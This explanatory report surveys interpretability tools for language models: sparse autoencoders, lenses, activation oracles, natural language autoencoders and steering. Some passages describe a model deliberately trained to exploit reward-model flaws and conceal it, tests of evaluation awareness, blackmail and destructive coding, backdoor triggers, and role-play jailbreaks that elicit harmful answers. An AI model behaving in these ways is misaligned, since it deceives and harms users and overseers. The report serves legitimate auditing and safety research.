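Few outsiders train their own dictionaries for every layer of a model, so what they can study depends on the sets others publish. Google DeepMind released the first large set, Gemma Scope, in 2024. It covered every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024).

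Its successor came out in December 2025 and covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3: 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind describes it as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab that it knows of (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). It includes tools for both the pretrained and the chat version of each size. For the chat versions, the team took the SAEs trained for the pretrained models and trained them further on the chat models' responses to real users' prompts.

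| Tool | Gemma 3 sizes | Layers | Latents | Target number active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs and transcoders, basic set | All five | Every layer | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
| SAEs, wider choice | All five | Four layers | 16k to 1 million | 10, 50, 150 |
| Transcoders, wider choice | All five | Four layers | 16k to 256k | 10, 50, 150 |
| Crosscoders | All five | Four layers together | 64k to 1 million | 50, 150 |
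| Cross-layer transcoders | 270M and 1B only | All layers together | 256k, 512k | 50, 150 |

The SAEs read from the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream of each layer. SAEs with a million latents exist only for the residual stream. Crosscoders are SAEs that work on several layers at once, so one latent can represent a concept spread across them. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends for most purposes the residual-stream SAEs with 256k latents (rounded to 262k in the announcement), of which 30 to 60 are active at a time.

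McDougall and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) explain a given share of the model's output with fewer latents than ordinary transcoders do. However, CLTs exist only for the two smallest models. One reason is that a CLT needs a separate set of decoder directions for every pair of an earlier and a later layer, so its parameter count grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Anyone tracing a circuit in the 27-billion-parameter model has to use ordinary transcoders, although Google DeepMind promotes the coverage of larger models as essential for studying behaviour that appears only at scale.

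The tools come under the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone use and adapt them, including commercially, if they give credit. To use them, an analyst also needs the Gemma 3 weights, which have their own terms.

McDougall and colleagues note that SAE quality has no agreed measure. They evaluate SAEs mainly by their reconstruction error and by how much worse the model predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations. Predictions consistently worsened more for the residual stream than for the other two places, though the results are plotted as curves without a single summary figure. They also eliminated latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens, which tend to be harder to interpret. Allowing more latents to be active improved the reconstructions but had little effect on how well automatic labels predicted the latents' activity.

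Results for other models give an idea of the size of the loss. A common measure, which *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines precisely, compares three runs of the model:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{reconstruction}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

CE is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Of the three runs, one replaces the activation with zeros, one replaces it with the SAE's reconstruction, and one leaves it unchanged. According to *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 77.6% of the variance in the activations and recovered 98.3% of the loss.

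The second figure looks better than it is because it is measured against a model ruined by replacing an activation with zeros. Suppose the cross-entropy is 2 with the original activation and 12 with zeros. The missing 1.7% of that gap then raises the cross-entropy by 0.17, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 16% on (geometric) average. The model still writes fluent text, but it differs somewhat from the one the analyst set out to study.

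### What the dictionaries miss

An SAE can reconstruct activations well from the wrong directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations, each built from about 20 of 3,200 known directions. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents each. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. Those three include JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, two techniques that Gemma Scope 2 combines.

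The fourth type, TopK, keeps a fixed number of latents for each activation. It found 43% of the directions in this test and 99.9% when all directions were equally common, but it had an advantage because the experimenters set it to keep the right number. Nobody knows the right number for a real model. In another artificial test, which Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, TopK's success rate fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of latents it kept rose from 20 to 50. The exact percentages probably don't carry over to Gemma, since real concepts are unlikely to be random directions, but the bias towards common concepts is a serious concern for anyone using SAEs to look for rare and dangerous behaviour.

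A larger dictionary captures concepts that a smaller one misses, but it also divides up concepts that the smaller one already captured. One latent for cities might become separate latents for American cities, capitals and ports, a problem known as splitting. A related problem is absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one's role. A latent for "Dallas" might also carry the information that Dallas is a city, leaving the general latent for cities inactive on that word. An inactive latent is therefore not good evidence that the model lacks the information. Partly to reduce absorption, Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training, which makes the first part of the dictionary work both alone and with the rest.

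The standard tests may also be too easy to pass. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts fixed at, or held close to, random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 for targeted changes to the model's output, against 0.72. In one of the three designs, though, each direction could move away from its random starting point as long as the cosine similarity stayed at 0.8 or more. At that limit, a direction of length 1 has a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction, and training can point that component somewhere useful, so this version could learn more than "random" suggests. Even so, a high score on these tests does not show that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses.

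### Linear probes and the case for SAEs

If SAEs isolate the concepts a model uses, their latents should detect those concepts well. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025 on 113 classification datasets and found that SAE latents offered little advantage over ordinary probes on the original activations. Newer designs have not changed this much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a new type that beat the available alternatives on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, but was only marginally better than those alternatives on the 113 datasets.

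Some earlier successes for SAEs depended on comparisons with weak baselines. One study reported that SAE classifiers outperformed probes that used only the last token of a text. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that in Kantamneni's tests this apparent advantage shrank once the probes, like the SAE classifiers, could combine information from the whole text. They add that other differences between the studies may also have contributed.

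SAEs have done badly in control tasks too. In a test of steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language, a direction computed from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the SAE version scored 42.3. The two methods worked at different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

The usual defense of SAEs is that detecting a known concept is the wrong test for them. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial activations, probes averaged 0.974 and the best SAE about 0.88 on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. The probes were trained with correct labels for every concept, while the SAE had none. *SynthSAEBench* still describes the gap as a real limitation of current SAEs, and it is one for anyone who knows what to look for and has examples of it. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept the comparison with probes for such tasks, but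 say that a reusable dictionary can still help researchers explore a model before they have defined the concept they want.

Google DeepMind has moved towards this more limited use. It deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs before releasing Gemma Scope 2, but still expects the tools to help others, for example in debugging strange behaviour. It says that researchers used the first Gemma Scope to study hallucinations and to identify secret knowledge in a model. McDougall and colleagues are less interested in designing new kinds of SAE than in applying existing ones to real problems, and they invite others to find practical tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines.

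## Translating activations into words

An SAE gives its user a list of active latents whose labels are guesses. Other tools turn an activation into words directly. The simplest produce a ranked list of single words, and the most elaborate use a second language model trained to describe the activation.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens applies a model's final scoring step to the activations of an earlier layer. It works only if that layer already represents a concept in the same direction as the output does. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reviews evidence that the method is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

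Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for such changes of direction. It is the readout that found "Texas" so early in the Dallas example. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of the final residual stream per small change in one number of the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The sensitivities differ from text to text, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged them over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens:

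$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the position of the token whose activation changes, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. $W_U$ is the matrix of weights for the final scoring step, and "norm" is the rescaling the model normally applies before that step. If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

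Suppose vectors have only two numbers, and the final scoring step maps (0, 1) to "Texas" and (1, 0) to "the". If a middle layer represents Texas as (1, 0) and later layers turn this into (0, 1), the logit lens gives "the". The J-lens first multiplies the activation by the average effect of the later layers, so it gives "Texas".

An older correction, the tuned lens, uses a separate map for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. It predicts the next word better than the J-lens, but it tends to miss the model's intermediate steps. On one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

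Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept. The J-lens recovered the concept more reliably than the other two in every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. On multi-step prompts, removing the J-lens's direction for the concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction. This suggests the J-lens directions are closer to the ones the model computes with.

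Most of these results come from Claude, but the method needs only the weights and a small amount of text, and ten passages were enough for it to outperform the other lenses. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has published the code, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open-weight models.

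### What the lenses leave out

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens to name. "Prompt injection", the term for instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three are related. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, the readouts are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. Some lists in that range still make no sense to a human reader.

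A more serious limit is that the lens covers little of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that combinations of a few J-lens directions accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The rest also affects what the model writes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations for a Spanish passage. Claude then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, using information the swap had not changed. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a harmful behaviour could bypass the lens in the same way if training had made it routine, and they don't claim that monitoring these directions is sufficient.

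The averaging is part of the reason. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose effect on the output is both large and consistent across texts and positions. If a direction pushes the output different ways in different texts, its effects largely cancel out. The paper also proves that a direction the lens selects can explain an arbitrarily small share of the variance.

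Several papers propose improvements to the original. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) keeps only the pairs of positions with the largest sensitivities and treats the rest as noise. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the vocabulary problem by proposing whole phrases based on the source text and a clue to the first token. It then derives a direction for each phrase and scores how well that direction matches the activation. It can find "prompt injection" as one concept, but only if it proposes that phrase in the first step.

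### Activation oracles

Unlike a ranked list of words, an activation oracle can attempt to answer a specific question about an activation. It is a language model fine-tuned for that task. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles for Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each is a copy of the model it examines, with a small set of extra trained weights. An analyst runs the original model on some text, copies an activation into the oracle's residual stream, and types a question such as "What language is this text in?"

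Training uses about a million examples, and the researchers planted the answers to many of them. For instance, they instruct a model to bring up quantum mechanics, record its activations from later in the conversation, and train the oracle to answer a question about the topic. Other examples require the oracle to classify an activation or to predict the words before or after it. Training takes only 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B, and an analyst can apply the finished oracle to fine-tuned versions of the same model without retraining it.

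The answers are harder to trust than a lens readout. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10% in either direction. When asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up rationale about memorable brand names. The team used a minimal training recipe, which probably made both problems worse.

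*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a subtler problem, which it calls text inversion. An activation contains much information about the surrounding text, so an oracle can reconstruct that text and answer from it. Suppose an analyst asks whether a model treats a conversation as a test. If the text contains obvious signs of a test, the oracle may find them and answer "yes" whether or not the model used them, in which case the analyst learns only what reading the conversation would have shown.

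Researchers can reduce some of these problems. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then reverses the two options, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last. It compares the scores for the two words instead of relying on a single written answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes training on more varied conversations and using activations from several layers and tokens at once, but predicts only a partial improvement. Further training can also make oracles worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) documents blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles.

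### Training a natural language autoencoder

Unlike an oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not need training examples with known answers or an analyst who knows what to ask. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Training favours descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to specify what an activation means.

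Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, start with two copies of the target model, one for the verbalizer and one for the reconstructor. The activation replaces one token's vector in the verbalizer's fixed prompt. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation.

Untrained copies write nonsense, because a middle-layer activation is unlike any vector a model normally receives as a token. The team therefore begins with a warm start, cutting texts at random points and recording the activation at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 then reads the same truncated text and lists the four or five features that a model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The summaries are Claude's guesses about what another model would represent,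 and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these summaries introduce unknown biases.

The main training then repeats a short cycle. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch, the reconstructor turns each description back into an activation, and the software measures the squared error. The reconstructor learns by regression, which adjusts its weights directly to reduce the error. The verbalizer can't learn that way because its output is a sequence of separate words, which can't be changed by small amounts, so it learns by reinforcement. Each description gets a higher reward when its error is lower, and training makes the better descriptions of an activation more likely. A further penalty limits how far the verbalizer's writing can drift, which helps keep it readable.

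The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance from $\bar{h}$ is 0.8 and the average squared error is 0.24, the FVE is 0.7.

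The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. For the open-weight Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

Such a high score from a few paragraphs of text could mean that the two models have developed a private code. Something like this happened in early runs without the warm start, when the text sometimes became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished NLAs for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

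### Editing a rhyme

An accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that the target model uses the information in a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 does, using a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completes it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit.

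The team edited that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other to get a difference $\Delta$, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. At 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the method succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The plan may be spread over several tokens, or may have more influence at a layer other than the one the NLA reads.

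Another possible explanation is that the edit simply made the word "mouse" more likely, because the edited description contained it. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without changing "odd" or "even", and steered with the difference. Odd answers became much more common. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, but small details of the prompt changed the result, and the original behaviour did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public API.

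### Finding a planted motive

NLAs are most useful when investigators don't know what they are looking for. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the reply's language long before the reply began, often before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. The team therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

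To measure this kind of help, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its hidden aim was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. The Anthropic researchers had first trained it on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper that listed 52 supposed flaws, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

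An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the auditor. It could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use NLAs, SAEs or a search of the training data. To win, it had to establish that the model knew its habits were documented flaws in reward models, not just list the habits. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agent's reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had calibrated on 22 reports they graded by hand.

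Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the win rates for auditors without training data, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the other conditions.

| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of NLAs | Effect of SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12–15% wins, against under 3% without NLAs | No reliable improvement |
| All stages of training | More wins than without NLAs | No reliable improvement |
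| Pretraining text only, including the invented documents | No improvement | No reliable improvement |

In the last condition, the auditors often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once. They did better than auditors with all the data, who mostly searched the later stages of training, which didn't contain the documents.

A win rate of 12–15% is an improvement on under 3%, but at least 85% of attempts still fail. If attempts were independent, ten of them would produce at least one win about 72–80% of the time. The investigator would then have to recognise the right report among the wrong ones.

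The team placed the NLAs at the layer where earlier research had located a latent for reward-model bias. When NLAs were trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model, their explanations mentioned individual habits but not the idea that connected them. An outside auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

The comparison with SAEs is also slightly uneven. Both tools were trained on generic text that did not include the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained some information about them. The SAEs had latents for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias. In an earlier study, auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the misaligned model's own data. The comparison therefore favours NLAs when the incriminating data is unavailable, as it usually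 is for someone using an open-weight model.

### Descriptions that are wrong

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text never mentioned. The general theme was right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

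Reconstruction error is a weak guide to which claims in a description are true. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the results for single descriptions were noisy. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, even as the FVE rose.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that this follows from the training objective, which rewards descriptions that identify an activation, whether or not they are true. It cites Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle can work in the same way, because the false name still points the reconstructor towards Korean history.

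An analyst can check a claim about the text by reading it, but has no such check for claims about the model's reasoning, which matter most in an audit. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can also draw conclusions that the activation does not contain. Suppose an activation represents only an engineer, an affair and a planned shutdown. A verbalizer whose training data included descriptions of AI safety tests might add that the scene could be staged, even if the target model did not represent that possibility. Probes and SAEs are simpler, so they have less room to add such conclusions.

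The problem affects Anthropic's most striking findings. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the descriptions indicated that Claude recognised the test in 16% of cases, although it never wrote that it did. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% for ordinary conversations. This contrast is good evidence that the descriptions reflect something real, especially since making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the figures. The exact percentages are less meaningful, because the team counted a transcript if the description of any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens suggested a test, and a different number of tokens would have given a different result. On a test that tempts Claude to commit blackmail, the descriptions showed awareness less often than Claude's written reasoning did.

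NLAs may also miss information. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. The model may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can find it in the activations, and a verbalizer built from the same model could fail in the same way. But NLAs may be able to read information that linear probes and SAEs can miss because the model does not store it along directions. Nobody yet knows how much either effect matters in practice.

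### NLAs for open-weight models

Anthropic has released its code for training NLAs and a set of NLAs for open-weight models. Lin and Chanin announced in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that anyone can try two of them on Neuronpedia, for the chat versions of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each reads a single layer. Researchers can also send up to 120 requests an hour by default from their own software, with at most 16 tokens per request. That is enough to study selected passages but not to monitor a model in use. Even on private hardware, reading every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens, because an NLA writes around 500 tokens to describe each one.

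Other groups have started to build on the release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reproduces the recipe on Qwen3-8B and tests whether the descriptions reveal facts that the model can't or won't state, such as the native language of someone writing an essay in English. As a control, it also asks Qwen3-8B for each fact directly, in 32 wordings. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied four models from three families and found that an NLA also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model, with a noticeable loss of reconstruction quality only for the largest of the four. Anyone studying such a model could therefore avoid training a new NLA. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

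The strongest evidence that NLAs help in audits still comes from Claude models, whose weights aren't public. Someone with Gemma's weights can repeat the method and check its descriptions against other tools, but can't rerun the audit of the misaligned Haiku or verify the 12–15% win rate.

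## Changing a model's behaviour from the inside

The experiment that turned a rabbit into a mouse was an example of steering. The researchers used a natural language autoencoder to find the vector they added, but a simpler and more common way to find one needs only two sets of example texts.

### Steering with averages

Suppose an analyst wants a model to write more formally. She collects business letters and text messages about the same subjects, runs the model on both sets and records the residual stream at a middle layer. She then averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other:

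$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{formal}} - \bar{h}_{\text{informal}}$$

Anything the two sets have in common, such as their subjects, largely cancels out, so $v$ mostly reflects the difference in tone. When the model later writes a reply, software adds a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream at that layer, usually for every token:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha v$$

The remaining layers then process the new vector as usual. A positive $\alpha$ should make the reply more formal, and a negative one more casual.

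If $\alpha$ is too large, the added vector outweighs the rest of the activation. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one for formality and one for the subject of the text. The averages are (3, 1) for the letters and (1, 1) for the messages, so $v$ is (2, 0). Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each calculation. The table shows the result of adding $\alpha v$ to the activation (1, 4) and rescaling it to length 1.

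| $\alpha$ | Activation | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 4) | (0.24, 0.97) |
| 1 | (3, 4) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| 20 | (41, 4) | (1.00, 0.10) |

At $\alpha = 20$, later layers receive a strong signal to be formal but very little information about the subject.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the same subtraction to a model's whole character. Chat training teaches a model to respond as a helpful assistant. To find a direction that measures how closely a model keeps to that role, they instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 characters, such as a gamer or an oracle, and collected 1,200 answers for each. They subtracted the average activation across the characters from the average for the model's ordinary answers.

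As a check, the team found the direction along which the characters differed most. It was similar to the first direction in all three models, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 would mean the same direction). The direction also seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. When the team added it to pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama, the models more often described themselves in terms of supportive jobs, such as therapist or consultant.

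The effect of steering a model away from its assistant persona depends on the strength of the steering. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen replied without steering that it was Qwen. With some steering it claimed to be "Alex Carter, a seasoned software developer", and with more it gave its name as C-17 and said it prayed "to the god of the code". Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose at extreme strengths. In a separate test, strong steering away from the assistant persona made the output worse in general.

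The direction can also be used to measure how far a model has drifted from the assistant persona, without changing the model. Lu and colleagues tested three models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI models playing the users. The three models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The further they had drifted, the more likely they were to answer a harmful question, though the correlation was moderate (0.39–0.52). Distance from the assistant persona is only a warning sign, because playing an angel took the model about as far as playing a demon but led to fewer harmful answers.

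Constant steering would affect every reply, including good ones, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which acts only when the model drifts too far:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ has length 1, $\langle h, v \rangle$ measures how far the activation extends along it, and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed. If $\tau$ is 5, the formula adds $3v$ to an activation that reaches only 2 and leaves one that reaches 7 unchanged. The team set $\tau$ close to the assistant's typical value and capped activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

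They tested this on 1,100 prompts that try to get harmful answers by assigning the model a role. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65–89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. If 80% of attempts succeeded without capping, a 60% reduction would still leave about a third of all attempts successful. The team chose the best settings by trying many on these same tests, so the benefit would probably be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

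In one replayed conversation, a simulated user in distress told Llama that they wanted to leave the world behind. The ordinary model endorsed the idea, while the capped one recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. Such cases are encouraging, but real users may behave differently from simulated ones. The results also may not carry over to many current products, because none of the three models has a mixture-of-experts design or was set to reason at length before answering.

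### Qwen-Scope

An analyst can also take a steering direction from a published SAE. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides 14 groups of SAEs, two for each of seven Qwen models from Alibaba. Each group covers every layer of its model, and a model's two groups differ in how many latents can be active at once and sometimes in dictionary size.

| Model | Version | Latents per layer | Active per token |
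|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Pretrained | 32k | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Pretrained | 64k | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Pretrained | 32k or 128k | 50 or 100, respectively |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Pretrained | 32k | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Pretrained | 64k | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Chat | 80k | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Pretrained | 32k or 128k | 50 or 100, respectively |

Alibaba's SAEs cover only the residual stream. Alibaba Cloud says the team trained them on 500 million tokens sampled from the models' own pretraining data, which is not public. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers other SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. These were trained on public text and also cover the attention and feed-forward outputs. Anyone can browse the latents of Alibaba's release on Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* without writing code.

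Deng and colleagues demonstrate four uses. The evidence is weakest for the first, control during inference (while the model is running). To find a direction, they compare how strongly each latent responds to two contrasting sets of text, then steer with the decoder direction of the latent that differs most. In one example, a model started mixing Chinese into an English reply, and suppressing a latent for Chinese stopped it. In another, activating a latent for classical Chinese changed the style of a modern story. Both are single examples with no success rates, and neither includes a comparison with a difference of averages, which beat an SAE in the language test on Llama 3.1 8B.

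The second use is evaluation. Deng and colleagues treat the latents that a benchmark activates as a fingerprint of the skills it tests. The overlap between two benchmarks $A$ and $B$ is the share of $A$'s latents that $B$ also activates:

$$\text{overlap}(A, B) = \frac{|F(A) \cap F(B)|}{|F(A)|}$$

The competition problems in MATH activate 63% of the latents for the school problems in GSM8K, but GSM8K activates only 10% of the latents for MATH. Deng and colleagues conclude that a test suite containing MATH can drop GSM8K with little loss, but MATH does not activate the other 37% of GSM8K's latents, and they did not test the smaller suite. They have better evidence for a related measure of how repetitive a benchmark's questions are. Across 17 benchmarks, this measure had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with a conventional one that requires running 26 versions of a model on every question.

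The team built a classifier that flags a text as toxic if any of a few chosen latents is active on any token. On English text it scored above 0.90 on F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The same latents worked fairly well for Russian and French but much less well for Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. With a tenth of the labelled examples, the classifier kept 99% of its performance. The paper doesn't compare it with a linear probe, the obvious alternative.

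The team also used SAEs to decide which safety examples to write. They looked for safety-related latents that the existing training examples never activated, had a language model write examples to activate them, and discarded those that didn't. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on different mixtures of general and safety data.

| Safety examples added to general training data | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
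|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 written without SAEs | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 written with SAEs | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

The SAE-guided examples improved accuracy because the model refused fewer harmless requests, though it also answered slightly more harmful requests than with either of the other mixtures of 8,000 examples. Alibaba Cloud claims that the method makes training data about 15 times more efficient, which matches the ratio of 120,000 to 8,000. That figure is questionable because accuracy was lower with 40,000 existing examples (70.25%) than with 8,000.

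Deng and colleagues first tried to reduce unwanted switches of language through fine-tuning. They penalised high scores for a language's latents on text in other languages. With the larger of two training sets, this cut the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with unwanted Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22%. For Qwen3-8B the share fell from 0.96% to 0.66%, barely better than the 0.70% that two rival methods each achieved. Deng and colleagues say that their method consistently beat the alternatives, but it failed to do so in one of their twelve comparisons. Qwen3-8B also scored about two points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

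The same penalty would not work for endless repetition, because the latents involved are also active when a model has good reason to repeat something, such as when it restates a user's question. The team instead used steering to produce bad examples for reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model wrote several normal responses and one steered towards repetition, and training taught it to avoid the steered one. In all three models tested, repetition fell faster and much further than with ordinary reinforcement learning, while changes in other scores were mixed. An earlier attempt to steer models towards better answers had failed, partly because steering could not produce correct reasoning over several steps.

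Qwen's SAEs have stricter terms than its models. The page for one of the SAEs lists a custom licence and bans the use of interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". It also bans harmful content that violates "socialist core values", and any breach automatically ends the user's authorisation. The paper promotes the SAEs as tools for development, but it is unclear whether a company that used them to steer its own product would break the first rule. A company could avoid this question by steering with a difference of averages computed from the Apache-licensed Qwen weights.

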